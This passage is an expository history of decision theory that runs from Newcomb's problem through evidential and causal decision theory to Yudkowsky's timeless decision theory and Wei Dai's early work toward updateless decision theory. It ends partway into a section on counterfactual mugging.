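# How Newcomb's problem and the critique of AIXI led to embedded decision theory

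## Newcomb's problem and the two standard decision theories

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when she is unsure what her choices will lead to. The usual advice is to maximize expected utility. For each available act, the agent multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability if she did the act, and adds up the products. She then picks the act with the highest total. She will carry out only one act, so most of this reasoning is about acts she will never do. Such reasoning is harder to make sense of when the agent is part of the world she reasons about, rather than separate from it as a chess player is from the board. Her choice then has causes like any other event, and somebody else may know those causes well enough to predict it. In that case, it is unclear what it means for her to consider an act she will not take.

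Embedded decision theory grew out of two bodies of work. One began with Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from the 1960s about a choice that somebody has already predicted, and led to timeless and updateless decision theory. The other began with criticism of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learning agent, which weights all computable environments by simplicity and picks the action with the highest expected reward. By 2018 researchers were presenting the two as work on one problem. Much of the shared vocabulary comes from the work on Newcomb's problem, which is older.

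### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. Nozick returned to it in 1974 and 1993, as Schmidtz and Wright (2008) note in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*.

In the usual version of Newcomb's problem, you can take an opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both it and a transparent box ("two-boxing"). The transparent box holds $1,000, and the opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast your choice. She put the million in the opaque box if she expected you to take only that box, and left it empty if she expected you to take both. She has since gone away, and you know all of this. A predictor can be a person or anything else that forecasts an agent's choice and acts on the forecast before the agent chooses.

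| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The case for taking one box is that people who do so almost always find $1 million in it, while people who take both almost always leave with $1,000. The case for taking both is that the money is already in the opaque box or it isn't, and either way the two boxes together hold $1,000 more than the opaque box alone. Decision theorists call this a dominance argument, because one option is better in every possible state of the world. *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, Gardner's 1974 column for *Scientific American*, printed Nozick's comments on readers' letters about an earlier column. Of the first 148 readers who tried to resolve the puzzle, 89 would take one box and 37 would take both; the rest proposed to cheat or rejected the set-up. Letters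 to a magazine are a poor survey, but they suggest that neither answer is a simple mistake.

### Evidential decision theory

Both sides can accept the same formula for expected utility, EU(a) = Σ P(o if a) × U(o), where a is an act, o ranges over the outcomes and U(o) is the value of o, but they interpret the "if" differently. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) follows the philosopher James Joyce in saying that the rival theories share an account of how to value prospects but differ on the standpoint from which an agent should judge what her acts would bring about.

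Evidential decision theory (EDT) reads "if" as ordinary conditional probability, P(o | a), which is P(o and a) divided by P(a). The agent asks how good the news would be if she learned that she had done a. Suppose that the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice she forecasts. Then, counting utility in dollars:

- one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

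So an agent who follows EDT takes one box, because its expected payoff is much higher. She would do the same with a far less accurate predictor. If the predictor's accuracy is q, one-boxing has the higher expected payoff whenever q × $1,000,000 exceeds (1 − q) × $1,001,000 + q × $1,000, which simplifies to q > 0.5005. Many of Gardner's correspondents worked out the same threshold. The two arguments therefore conflict even when the predictor is only slightly more accurate than a coin toss.

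The definition of conditional probability divides by P(a), so it gives no answer when P(a) is zero. EDT therefore cannot evaluate one-boxing for an agent who is certain that she will two-box. If she has a little doubt, the conditional probability is defined, but using it can still lead to a bad choice. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an agent who must choose between $1 and $100, and who knows that, very rarely, a cosmic ray makes her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done. If that happens, she needs a $1,000 check-up. Suppose she happens to expect to take the $1. Then in nearly all the cases where she takes the $100, a ray has struck her, so conditional on taking it she expects to lose about $900. She therefore takes the $1, which confirms her expectation.

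### Causal decision theory and the do-operator

Under causal decision theory (CDT), the agent chooses the act with the best effects. In the version that matters most for the later history, she represents the world with a causal graph, a diagram with a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. She evaluates an act a by the probability P(o | do(a)) of each outcome o. Judea Pearl introduced the do-operator to distinguish setting a variable from observing it.

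The causal graph of Newcomb's problem forks at the agent's predisposition, meaning whatever the predictor studied about her. One path runs from the predisposition to her act and then to the outcome. The other runs from the predisposition to the prediction, then to the contents of the opaque box, and then to the same outcome. An agent who conditions on one-boxing treats her act as evidence about her predisposition, and therefore about the prediction and the box, so she becomes more confident that the box is full. To compute do(one box), she instead deletes the arrow into the act, sets the act to one-boxing, and recalculates only what lies downstream of it. The predisposition, the prediction and the box keep the probabilities they had before. This operation is an intervention, which sets a variable from outside the causal model and cuts its links to whatever normally determines it.

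Let p be the agent's probability that the opaque box is full. An intervention on her act leaves p alone, so:

- one box: p × $1,000,000
- two boxes: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both boxes gains exactly $1,000 more than taking one, whatever the value of p, so the CDT agent takes both. If she knows herself well enough to be sure that she will two-box, she puts p at about 0.01 and values two-boxing at $11,000, as an EDT agent would. She values one-boxing at $10,000, while the EDT agent values it at $990,000. The two theories disagree here only about the value of one-boxing.

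CDT is older than its graphical form. Robert Stalnaker suggested in a 1972 letter to David Lewis that an agent should use the probability of the conditional "if I were to do this, that would be the case", and Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the idea in 1978. Lewis preferred to average over hypotheses about what depends causally on the agent's present acts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, these formulations agree about Newcomb's problem. Graphs make it easier to see that the agent must disregard everything her act would reveal about its causes to reach their shared answer.

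Some causal theorists have acknowledged that this involves a fiction. Christopher Hitchcock held in 1996 that an agent should pretend, while she deliberates, that her act is free of causal influence. Isaac Levi denied that a deliberating agent has any degrees of belief about what she will do. Joyce replied that she may have them, but that an agent who regards herself as free need not fit them to the evidence she had beforehand. When an act is correlated only with its own effects, as in most choices people make, P(o | a) and P(o | do(a)) are equal, and EDT and CDT give the same advice. The pretence matters when something else in the world responds to the same facts about the agent that produce her choice.

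### The smoking lesion

The simple argument for EDT in Newcomb's problem is that its followers get the million. The standard example against EDT is the smoking lesion, which Brian Skyrms introduced in 1980. It is set in an imaginary world where smoking does not cause cancer. Instead, an arterial lesion causes a love of smoking and, 99% of the time, a fatal cancer. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time. An agent who cannot observe or control whether she has the lesion must decide whether to smoke. Smoking is worth $1,000 to her, and avoiding the cancer is worth $1,000,000.

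The CDT agent smokes, because intervening on smoking doesn't change whether she has the lesion, and she gains $1,000 either way. The EDT agent treats smoking as evidence that she has the lesion. She refrains whenever her probability of cancer is more than 0.001 higher given that she smokes than given that she refrains, and so gives up a pleasure to avoid a symptom of the lesion. Nozick had already described a case of this kind. A man does not know which of two men is his father. One of them carried a gene that kills people in their middle thirties and also gives them a taste for scholarship. The son would prefer an academic life, but he becomes a baseball player because that choice would suggest that the healthier man is his father. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild".

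Defenders of EDT can answer with the tickle defence, which Ellery Eells developed in the early 1980s. If the lesion works by making people want to smoke, the agent can notice that desire before she decides. Once she has taken it into account, smoking gives her no further evidence about the lesion, so she may as well smoke. Yudkowsky and Soares reject EDT, but because of this defence they recommend that philosophers drop the smoking lesion as a test case. The defence is a problem for anyone drawn to EDT by the million dollars, because an agent with the same insight into her own beliefs and desires can set aside the evidence her choice would give her about the prediction, and EDT then also leads her to take both boxes. The argument also relies on her self-knowledge. Simon Huttegger, who revived this way of reconciling the two theories in 2023, notes that they may still recommend different choices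 if the predictor knows more than the agent does about how she decides.

Many people would like to take one box in Newcomb's problem and also smoke in the smoking problem. Gibbard and Harper argued that no consistent agent can do both, because the two problems have the same structure. In each, a background process that the agent's act cannot affect determines the larger payoff (the million dollars, or avoiding cancer), and she controls only the smaller one (the thousand dollars, or the pleasure of smoking).

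### When the predictor is a copy

Lewis observed in 1979 that the problem does not need the predictor, who may seem to be its suspicious element. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two people who reason in exactly the same way must each cooperate or defect, and they cannot communicate. If both cooperate, each receives $1,000,000. If both defect, each receives $1,000. If only one defects, the defector receives $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing.

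These are the payoffs of Newcomb's problem, where the twin's cooperation corresponds to the full box and defecting corresponds to taking the extra $1,000. The EDT agent cooperates because her own cooperation is strong evidence that her twin is cooperating too. The CDT agent defects because she cannot affect her twin's choice and gets $1,000 more by defecting, whatever her twin does. Her twin reasons the same way, so they each leave with $1,000.

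In this version, the two choices match because both twins go through the same reasoning, without anyone predicting what they will do. The choices would match whether the twins decided at the same moment or in either order. The setup is also less fanciful than Newcomb's. Perfect twins may not exist, but people who expect one another to think alike do, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts some real prisoner's dilemmas among the realistic Newcomb problems.

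### The case for taking both boxes

CDT is the prevailing view among philosophers who distinguish the two theories, and its defenders know that one-boxers end up richer. One-boxers taunt them about this with the question that Lewis used as the title of his 1981 paper, *Why Ain'cha Rich?* Lewis replies that two-boxers never had a choice about the million, because their opaque boxes were already empty when they chose and "the riches were reserved for the irrational". Gibbard and Harper had already argued that someone who is good at predicting behaviour and pays well for predicted irrationality will make irrational people rich. On this view, comparing the two groups' winnings is unfair because the one-boxers had more money in front of them. The fair comparison is between what the same person would get from the same boxes by taking one or both, and taking both always yields $1,000 more. Causal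 theorists such as Howard Sobel hold that even if the predictor is certain to be right, a one-boxer who gets the million would have done better to take both boxes.

Lewis did not think that this should persuade his opponents. He asked whether a one-boxer must at least admit that a predictor could reward irrationality, whatever rationality turns out to be. Suppose the predictor announces that she will now leave a million exactly when she foresees a choice that is irrational by EDT's standard. If that choice is one-boxing, the agent expects to find a million if she takes one box and nothing if she takes both, which makes one-boxing rational by EDT's standard after all. Supposing that it is two-boxing leads to the same contradiction. No such predictor is possible, so a one-boxer can consistently deny that she could ever foresee a rich reward for being irrational. Lewis called the result a standoff.

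Yudkowsky and Soares reject the claim that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality. They argue that it assumes one-boxing is irrational, which is the point in dispute. They grant that one can always invent a dilemma that rewards a silly rule, such as one where a predictor enriches only people who choose whichever option comes first in the alphabet. But Newcomb's predictor responds only to what people will do, so anyone who predictably takes one box gets the million, whatever their reason. This reply seems right as far as the charge of irrationality goes, but it does not answer the dominance argument, which is what persuades two-boxers in the first place.

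According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, causal theorists may accept that a rational person who expects to face Newcomb's problem should cultivate a disposition to take one box, since the disposition will lead the predictor to fill that box. They can still hold that taking only one box is irrational once the boxes are in place. This position is consistent, but it means that a thoroughly rational person would have good reason to become someone who acts irrationally.

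## Timeless decision theory: choosing the output of a computation, 2006–2010

In Lewis's twin prisoner's dilemma, a CDT agent defects even though she knows her twin will do exactly what she does. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter thought people in this position should cooperate, and in *Metamagical Themas* (1985) he called the reasoning behind this superrationality. Rational players who face the same problem will reach the same answer, so each should compare only the outcomes in which everybody makes the same choice. Mutual cooperation is better for each player than mutual defection, so they cooperate. This argument works for perfect twins, but it gives little guidance about a partner who reasons only somewhat as you do, and it doesn't cover other kinds of decision.

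In *Good and Real*, published in May 2006, Gary Drescher argued that people can make real choices in a deterministic world, and that an act can be a means to an end without causing it, as when someone in Newcomb's problem takes one box for the sake of the million. *Timeline of decision theory*, a wiki page started by Issa Rice, labels the years before the book "the bad old days" and groups the book with the two theories that followed by 2010.

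Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the earlier of these, timeless decision theory (TDT). He worked on artificial intelligence at the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI). In August 2009 he posted a summary, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, on the discussion site LessWrong. He then gave the argument at length in *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010), where he claimed to have formalized superrationality. In his shortest statement of the theory, an agent should choose as if she controlled the result of the abstract computation that she carries out, and with it the result of every other instance or simulation of that computation.

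### Why Yudkowsky wanted to replace CDT

Causal theorists can accept that a rational person would want to become a one-boxer before the prediction. Yudkowsky regards this as a fault in CDT. He calls a decision procedure reflectively inconsistent if an agent who uses it wishes that she used a different one. By CDT's own standard, an agent who can rewrite her own program and expects to face Newcomb's problem tomorrow should rewrite herself to take only one box, because this will cause the predictor to fill that box. If she first hears of the problem after the predictor has left, by the same standard she should leave her program alone and take both boxes. This matters in practice for an AI system that can modify itself, and *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* gives this as a reason to want reflective consistency.

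Wishing to reason differently isn't always a sign of faulty reasoning. If a predictor pays only people who choose by alphabetical order, anyone would want to choose that way. Yudkowsky therefore limits the test to what he calls decision-determined problems, where the only thing about the agent that affects her payoff is what she chooses, now or later. CDT does well on a narrower class, in which only acts the agent has already performed can affect what happens to her. Newcomb's problem belongs to the wider class, since the predictor responds to the agent's decision and not to how she reaches it. Nozick's original version doesn't quite qualify, because his predictor also leaves the box empty if it expects the agent to decide by tossing a coin.

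Derek Parfit's hitchhiker is a less artificial example. A traveller whose car has broken down in a desert asks a passing driver to take her home, and promises to pay him when they arrive. The driver is selfish and a good judge of character. In Yudkowsky's version, the trip costs him $20, and he will take her only if he expects her to pay him $100. A CDT agent has no reason to pay once she is home, and the driver can tell this from her face, so he leaves her in the desert. Real drivers are worse at reading faces, but Yudkowsky argues that even a very slight ability to do so makes CDT's expected utilities slightly wrong.

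He also describes a case where a CDT agent would pay to remain ignorant. Suppose that in 10% of cases the predictor waits for the agent's choice and fills the box accordingly, and in the other 90% the predictor fills it beforehand. A CDT agent who doesn't know which case she faces takes one box, because this has a 10% chance of causing the million to appear, worth $100,000 on average, and costs her only $1,000. The predictor foresees this, so she gets the million either way. But suppose a friend offers, before the predictor acts, to tell her which case it will be. She will probably hear that the predictor is going first. She would then take both boxes, and the predictor would foresee that too, leaving her with $1,000, so she should pay the friend not to tell her.

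Causal theorists have a reply to the charge of inconsistency. Joyce imagined a two-boxer, Rachel, who admits she would like to be someone who leaves the $1,000 behind. She envies the options such people have, but that doesn't commit her to approving of their choice. Yudkowsky concedes that he has not shown CDT to be irrational. He claims only that it is reflectively inconsistent on a class of problems that includes some from real life. The examples are a reason to look for another theory, but they don't weaken the dominance argument.

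### A node for an unknown output

Yudkowsky's construction starts with a defect in ordinary causal graphs. Suppose two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, are about to multiply 678 by 987. You have examined both down to their transistors and found nothing wrong, but you haven't done the multiplication. Someone you trust tells you that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168, and you consider these equally likely.

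In an ordinary causal graph, two events that do not affect each other become independent once you know the state of everything that influences them. Since you know the full state of both machines, the graph implies a 25% chance that Mongolia shows 669,186 while Neptune shows 669,168. But you are almost certain that this won't happen. Seeing one display would tell you what was on the other, even if no signal could have travelled between them.

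Such correlations usually have a physical explanation. If somebody had written the same number on two sheets of paper and sent one to each place, reading either sheet would help you predict the other, but only until you learned the number at its source. With the calculators, you have no physical facts left to learn, only a logical one, the product of two numbers. Yudkowsky therefore adds a node for the output of the multiplication, with an arrow to each display, and the graph then gives the right probabilities.

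The node represents a gap in a reasoner's knowledge, which the calculation treats as it would an unobserved common cause. Yudkowsky does not mean that numbers physically act on machines. A reasoner who knew every logical consequence of her beliefs would not need the node.

### The decision as an output

Yudkowsky then treats the agent's own decision as the output of a computation. Human decisions have causes, and people predict one another's decisions all the time. Medical researchers assign patients to treatments by coin toss because their own choices might reflect something they had noticed about the patients. An accurate graph should therefore show the causes of decisions, including the decision of the person using the graph. It should also show everything else that depends on the same computation.

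A TDT agent proceeds as follows.

1. She draws a causal graph of her situation, including the physical process that carries out her own reasoning.
2. She adds a node for each known computation whose output she doesn't know, with arrows to every physical process that runs it.
3. She identifies her decision with one of these nodes, D, which represents the output of the computation that she is now using to decide.
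4. She conditions on what she knows, including the starting state of that computation.
5. For each available act a, she sets D to a, follows the arrows to everything downstream, and works out the expected utility. She then does the act with the highest total.

In symbols, she maximizes EU(a) = Σ P(o if do(D = a)) × U(o), where P already reflects everything else she knows. The formula refers to itself because D is the output of the computation that evaluates it. She avoids an endless regress by supposing an output instead of rerunning the computation to find it.

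To apply this to Newcomb's problem, Yudkowsky imagines Andy, a person whose mind runs on a computer as a repeatable program. At 7 a.m. the predictor copies Andy and his surroundings. She runs the copy through the problem and fills the opaque box if the copy takes only that box. Andy himself chooses at 8 a.m. As with the two calculators, an observer who knew Andy's exact state at 7 a.m. but hadn't worked out his choice would still expect the two choices to match.

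The graph has arrows from both Andy's state at 7 a.m. and D to the copy's choice and to Andy's own act at 8 a.m. The copy's choice determines what is in the opaque box, and the box's contents and Andy's act together determine his payoff. If Andy follows CDT, he deletes the arrows into his act and sets the act. The probabilities of the copy's choice and the box's contents don't change, so taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking one. If he follows TDT, he sets D. If he sets it to "one box", the copy also takes one box, the predictor fills the opaque box, and Andy gets $1,000,000. If he sets it to "both boxes", the copy takes both, the predictor leaves the opaque box empty, and Andy gets $1,000. He therefore takes one box. Lewis's twins cooperate for the same reason, since one node determines both their choices.

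The predictor need not run an exact copy. In the well-known story, the young Gauss found the sum of the numbers from 1 to 100 without adding them one at a time, and a predictor might likewise have a shortcut that reliably agrees with Andy's own reasoning. If the shortcut sometimes fails, Yudkowsky draws an arrow from D to the prediction and attaches a probability of error. He calls this treatment somewhat ad hoc. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, the three theories compare like this:

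| Theory | What the agent supposes | What can change | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | She learns that she does a | Anything correlated with the act | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| CDT | do(act = a) | Effects of the physical act | p × $1,000,000 | p × $1,000,000 + $1,000 |
| TDT | do(D = a) | Anything downstream of the output | $990,000 | $11,000 |

Here p is the CDT agent's probability that the box is full. TDT and EDT give the same values in Newcomb's problem, but a TDT agent, like a CDT agent, calculates them using an intervention. She intervenes on a logical node instead of the physical act, so the intervention affects the prediction as well as the act.

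Yudkowsky defends the move with a story about Bob, a causal theorist who watches a thousand other people play. Bob infers the contents of the box from each player's choice and is always right. When his own turn comes, he deletes the connection between choice and contents. Yudkowsky asks why Bob should be a special case. Bob also has to imagine that Andy's program, or his own, returns one answer when the predictor runs it and another when the player does. He can see that this is impossible, just as two working calculators must give the same answer for 678 times 987.

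The argument works against CDT, but TDT has a similar difficulty. Andy's program can return only one output from his starting state, so at least one of the suppositions he makes about D is logically impossible. Yudkowsky allows such suppositions as long as the agent cannot yet see the contradiction. A TDT agent therefore ignores the mathematical facts that fix her program's output, much as a CDT agent ignores the physical causes of her act. This does less harm in TDT because the act and the prediction still agree, but the agent is still setting a variable that something else determines.

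### Why a TDT agent still smokes

In the smoking lesion problem, the lesion gives the agent a love of smoking before she starts to deliberate, and nothing about it depends on the output of her decision computation. Setting D to "smoke" therefore doesn't change her probability of having the lesion, so she smokes for the extra $1,000, as a CDT agent would. In the 2010 paper, Yudkowsky replaces cigarettes with chewing gum, which protects against fatal throat abscesses in a population where a gene causes both the abscesses and a habit of chewing. Among people with the gene, 89% of chewers and 99% of non-chewers die. Among people without it, the figures are 8% and 11%. If an agent's probability of having the gene is g, chewing lowers her risk of death by 0.03 + 0.07g, so she should chew whatever g is.

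This reasoning resembles the tickle defence, since the agent takes account of her desires before she chooses. But the tickle defence also leads an EDT agent to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. A TDT agent avoids this because she can know the starting state of her computation without knowing its output. Once she knows the starting state, she can learn nothing more about the lesion from her own case. She still doesn't know what she will decide, and the prediction depends on her decision.

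Gibbard and Harper held that Newcomb's problem has the same structure as cases of this kind. The structures differ on Yudkowsky's graphs, because the predictor's choice lies downstream of D and the lesion does not. He supports the distinction with Newcomb's Soda, a mirror image of Newcomb's problem. A clinical trial gives each subject one of two sodas at random. One soda creates an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream, and its drinkers later receive $1,000,000. The other creates an unconscious desire for vanilla. Each subject then chooses an ice cream and gets $1,000 for eating vanilla. In the past, 90% of those who chose each flavour had drunk the matching soda.

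An EDT agent values chocolate at $900,000 and vanilla at $101,000, so she eats chocolate. A TDT agent eats vanilla, because the sodas were assigned without reference to her decision. Yudkowsky posed the soda problem and Newcomb's problem to four friends who had never heard of the latter. Three of them took one box, and all four settled on vanilla, though one had first said chocolate. The sample is very small, but three of the four gave a pair of answers that neither EDT nor CDT recommends. The soda is a harder case for TDT than the lesion. The agent has no access to the new desire, so she can't condition on her full starting state and has to rely on the intervention alone to keep her choice from counting as evidence about the soda.

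### Which computations depend on the choice

A TDT agent needs to know what depends on D. Exact copies of the agent's computation clearly do, but the 2009 summary also includes "all instantiations of other computations dependent on that logical computation". Drescher questioned this clause in February 2010 in *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)*.

The word "dependent" is hard to define. In the 2010 paper, Yudkowsky lets two logical statements share a node when each is true if and only if the other is. A more general definition, on which a computation depends on D whenever the agent can infer its output from D, would include too much. Suppose a reliable informant tells the agent that she will take one box if and only if some remote digit of pi is even. She knows neither the digit nor what she will do, and she could infer from either choice whether the digit is even. If she cared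 about the digit, she might then take one box to make it even, although her choice cannot influence pi. She needs a notion of dependence stronger than inference, which a decision theory was supposed to provide.

Yudkowsky had already acknowledged this gap in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, which lists among the theory's "visible incompletenesses" graphs for computations that depend on other computations or reason about them without simulating them. The 2010 paper contains a partial answer. Yudkowsky draws the arrow from Andy's computation to an imperfect prediction of it because changing the computation would change the prediction, but changing the prediction would not change Andy. This reasoning gives a sensible graph for Newcomb's problem and would also rule out an arrow to the digits of pi. But it assumes we already know what would be different if a computation were different,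 so it doesn't explain how an agent could work out the arrows for herself.

A commenter on the summary raised a separate problem, in which you submit a program to play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma against programs that run TDT. Mutual cooperation gives each player 5, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 6 while the other player gets 0. If you submit a CDT program, each TDT program has an even chance of meeting yours or another TDT program. Its expected payoff is 2.5 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates. Your program defects and gets 6. A TDT program would have got 5, so even a TDT agent should submit a CDT program. Yudkowsky replied that the problem was outside the class he had designed the theory for, because the other programs respond to how your program's decision depends on theirs as well as to the decision itself. He left open who "acts first" when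 agents of this kind deal with one another.

TDT also gives an unwelcome answer in counterfactual mugging, in which a predictor tosses a coin, asks the agent for money if it lands tails, and rewards her on heads only if she would have paid on tails. A TDT agent who has seen tails refuses to pay. Before she sets D, she conditions on what she knows, including the result of the toss. The coin doesn't depend on D, so it shows tails in every outcome she considers, and paying only loses her money. In the hitchhiker problem, the driver's decision does depend on D, so when the traveller supposes that she won't pay, she also supposes that the driver leaves her in the desert, even though she is in fact already home.

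Before the toss, the agent would have preferred to be someone who pays, which is the kind of regret for which Yudkowsky criticized CDT. But his definition of a decision-determined problem excludes this case because it covers only decisions that the agent actually faces at some point. If the coin lands heads, the predictor responds to a decision that the agent never has to make.

### Whether criticism of AIXI played a part

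Yudkowsky gives three motives for timeless decision theory: the poor results of CDT agents when somebody predicts them, the impossible worlds these agents have to imagine, and the needs of an AI system that can rewrite itself. For background, his 2009 summary refers readers to the debate over Newcomb's problem and to Pearl's work on causality. The summary doesn't mention AIXI or Solomonoff induction, the theory of prediction on which Hutter built AIXI, and neither appears in the 2010 paper's case against CDT or in its construction of the new graphs.

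Even so, both texts contain the idea that an agent is part of her world. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* lists "that you are embedded within physics" among the things readers should already understand. There, Yudkowsky complains that Pearl's surgery requires people to "pretend that our actions are divorced from the rest of the universe", and offers TDT as a remedy. In the paper, he writes that physics has "no Cartesian boundary between atoms within the skull and atoms without".

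In these passages Yudkowsky criticizes the standard use of causal graphs, which he could do without referring to AIXI. They are good evidence that work on TDT led to the idea of an embedded agent by its own route, but weaker evidence that the two lines of work were independent, because Yudkowsky also criticized AIXI and may have brought the same picture of an agent to both subjects.

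## Updateless decision theory and its motives, 1997–2010

A TDT agent updates her beliefs on everything she has observed before she works out what to choose. Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai posted on LessWrong in August 2009, omits this step. A UDT agent picks the output that is best according to her initial beliefs, even after she has learned which possible world she is in. Dai came to decision theory by asking what someone should believe if an experimenter may have copied her.

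### A coin toss and a copied mind

In September 1997 Dai described a thought experiment in *copying related probability question*, a message to a mailing list he had just joined. An experimenter gives a volunteer a sleeping pill and tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he makes an exact duplicate of her and wakes the two women in separate, identical rooms. If it lands tails, he makes no copy and wakes her in one of the rooms. He asks whoever wakes up how likely it is that she is the clone, and how likely it is that the coin landed heads. He then tells the original that she is not the clone and asks her about the coin again. Dai thought two sets of answers were defensible.

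| Question | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Are you the clone? | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Did the coin land heads? | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| You are not the clone. Did it land heads? | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Set A starts with a probability of 1/2 for heads, since waking up gives no evidence about how a fair coin landed, and splits it equally between the original and the clone. Ruling out the clone leaves 1/4 for heads against 1/2 for tails. Set B starts with equal probabilities for the three people who might be waking up: the original after heads, the clone after heads, and the original after tails.

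Dai preferred set B. Yudkowsky answered the next day with set A, so the two were already disagreeing about copies twelve years before Dai proposed UDT and Yudkowsky proposed TDT. Dai replied with a bet. If the original puts heads at 1/3, she should think it fair to lose $3 on heads and win $1.50 on tails. But the original is there to take the bet however the coin lands, so she loses $3 half the time and wins $1.50 half the time. The experimenter therefore makes an average of 75 cents a run from her, but nothing from an original who puts heads at 1/2.

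Hal Finney, another member of the list, thought that beliefs and betting odds might differ once people can be copied. Copying increases the number of people who see heads, but it also divides whatever they win among them. A subject who correctly assigns heads a probability of 2/3 may still have to bet as if it were 1/2. Dai noted a different consequence a few days into the thread. If set B is right, then something like the self-indication axiom holds, at least for copies, meaning that your existence is evidence for hypotheses on which there are more people you might be. Both points came up again in 2009.

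### Weighting observers by a universal prior

In January 1998, Dai's *ANNOUNCE: the "everything" mailing list* invited people to discuss the idea that all possible universes exist. If they do, many of them contain someone with your exact experiences, and it is hard to say what you should expect to see next. A year later, Dai asked how much a computation adds to the total of conscious experience. He supposed that two computers running the same AI program on the same inputs should count twice, but found it less clear how to count them if the second only copies the state of the first after every step.

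Within a week he had an answer to the general question, which people later called UDASSA. The name stands for "universal distribution" plus "absolute self-selection assumption". *Summary of UDASSA*, Finney's account of the idea, defines the universal distribution by imagining a computer that runs a random program. The weight of a string of bits is the probability that the computer outputs that string. Since a random program begins with a particular sequence of n bits with probability 2⁻ⁿ, the weight is

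m(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), summed over the programs p that output x.

The distribution gives most of its weight to strings that some short program can produce. Ray Solomonoff had used it to predict the next item in a sequence of data. UDASSA applies it to observers, as the wiki page *UDASSA* explains. You encode a snapshot of a mind as a string of bits, and the string's weight is how likely you are to find yourself having that experience.

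A trivial program that counts 1, 2, 3 and so on will eventually print the code for every possible mind. Finney raised this in the 1999 thread because it seems to imply that we are probably products of such a program. UDASSA avoids the conclusion because only programs that output a particular string contribute to that string's weight. To output your mind's string, the counting program would need extra instructions for picking it out from all the others, and these would be about as long as the string itself. A program that simulates a universe with simple laws and specifies your location in it could be much shorter.

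Two people on Earth share the part of the program that describes the laws of physics, but one person's location may take a few more bits to specify than the other's. Each extra bit halves a person's weight, so someone whose location takes k fewer bits to specify counts 2ᵏ times as much, even though her experiences are no more vivid.

Dai himself thought the weights gave an agent little to act on. In a remark that Finney quoted back to him, he said they might explain why Finney was a human being and not some alien, but that Finney already knew he was human and could conclude nothing further from it. Much later, in a comment preserved in *UDASSA*, Dai called the theory his main approach to questions about observers "until I gave it up in favor of UDT". This is good evidence that he saw UDT at least partly as a replacement for a theory of observers.

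### From observers to decisions

By 2002 some members of Dai's list were reading decision theory. In a thread titled "being inside a universe", Finney reported that he had started Joyce's book on causal decision theory because Dai had recommended it. Three days later, in *SSA and game theory*, Dai (2002) considered a prisoner's dilemma in which neither player remembers which player she is. Each player serves one year in prison if both cooperate and five years if both defect. If only one defects, she serves three months and the other player serves ten years.

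Dai had earlier suggested that someone in this position should regard herself as both players. In 2002 he rejected the idea because it would lead her to cooperate, which he thought plainly wrong. If she expects the other player to cooperate, defecting cuts her sentence from a year to three months, so mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium. His conclusion was orthodox, but TDT and UDT later recommended cooperation between players who run the same computation on the same information. Finney replied to Dai two days later with ideas that, according to *Timeline of decision theory*, Dai came to regard as quite close to TDT.

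Dai's next step was to stop asking how likely an agent is to be one observer or another. Dai (2006), in *proper behavior for a mathematical substructure*, asked whether there is any difference between existing physically and existing mathematically, and proposed to settle it by considering how an ideal agent would decide. She would:

1. identify the mathematical structure that corresponds to her at this moment;
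2. identify the larger structures that contain her;
3. decide which of these she cares about;
4. deduce, for each option, what would follow in each of those structures if she took it;
5. take the option whose consequences she prefers overall.

This procedure replaces the probability of being a particular observer with how much the agent cares about each structure. Dai argued that it would not need to distinguish physical from mathematical existence, because an agent cannot tell which of the structures that contain her are physical, and would have no reason to disregard the others even if she could.

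Brent Meeker, another member, objected within hours. He thought the proposal assumed a dualism in which the agent is a mathematical structure and also stands outside it, caring and making decisions. Dai answered that he himself was a structure that cares and decides. He guessed that Meeker saw a dualism because the agent goes through the five steps instead of deducing what she will do, as she could with any other structure. He argued that an agent has to decide in order to find out what she will decide, because no agent can have a general method for predicting her own decisions. If such a method existed, someone could build an AI that applied it to itself and then did the opposite.

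The reply explains why an agent has to deliberate even if mathematics already fixes the result. It doesn't explain step 4, because all but one of her options are things the structure does not do, and Dai had not said how she could deduce what would follow from them. Yudkowsky had the same difficulty with TDT. In 2006, though, the charge that a theory of choice puts the agent outside her world came up in a conversation about whether mathematical objects exist, and neither participant mentioned AIXI or causal graphs.

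### Counterfactual mugging

In step 2 of the 2006 procedure, the agent keeps only the structures that contain her with everything she has seen so far. Counterfactual mugging, a problem that the LessWrong contributor Vladimir Nesov introduced in March 2009, makes this restriction look too narrow. In Dai's version, which swaps heads and tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100 if a coin lands heads. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if the predictor expects that the agent would have paid on heads.

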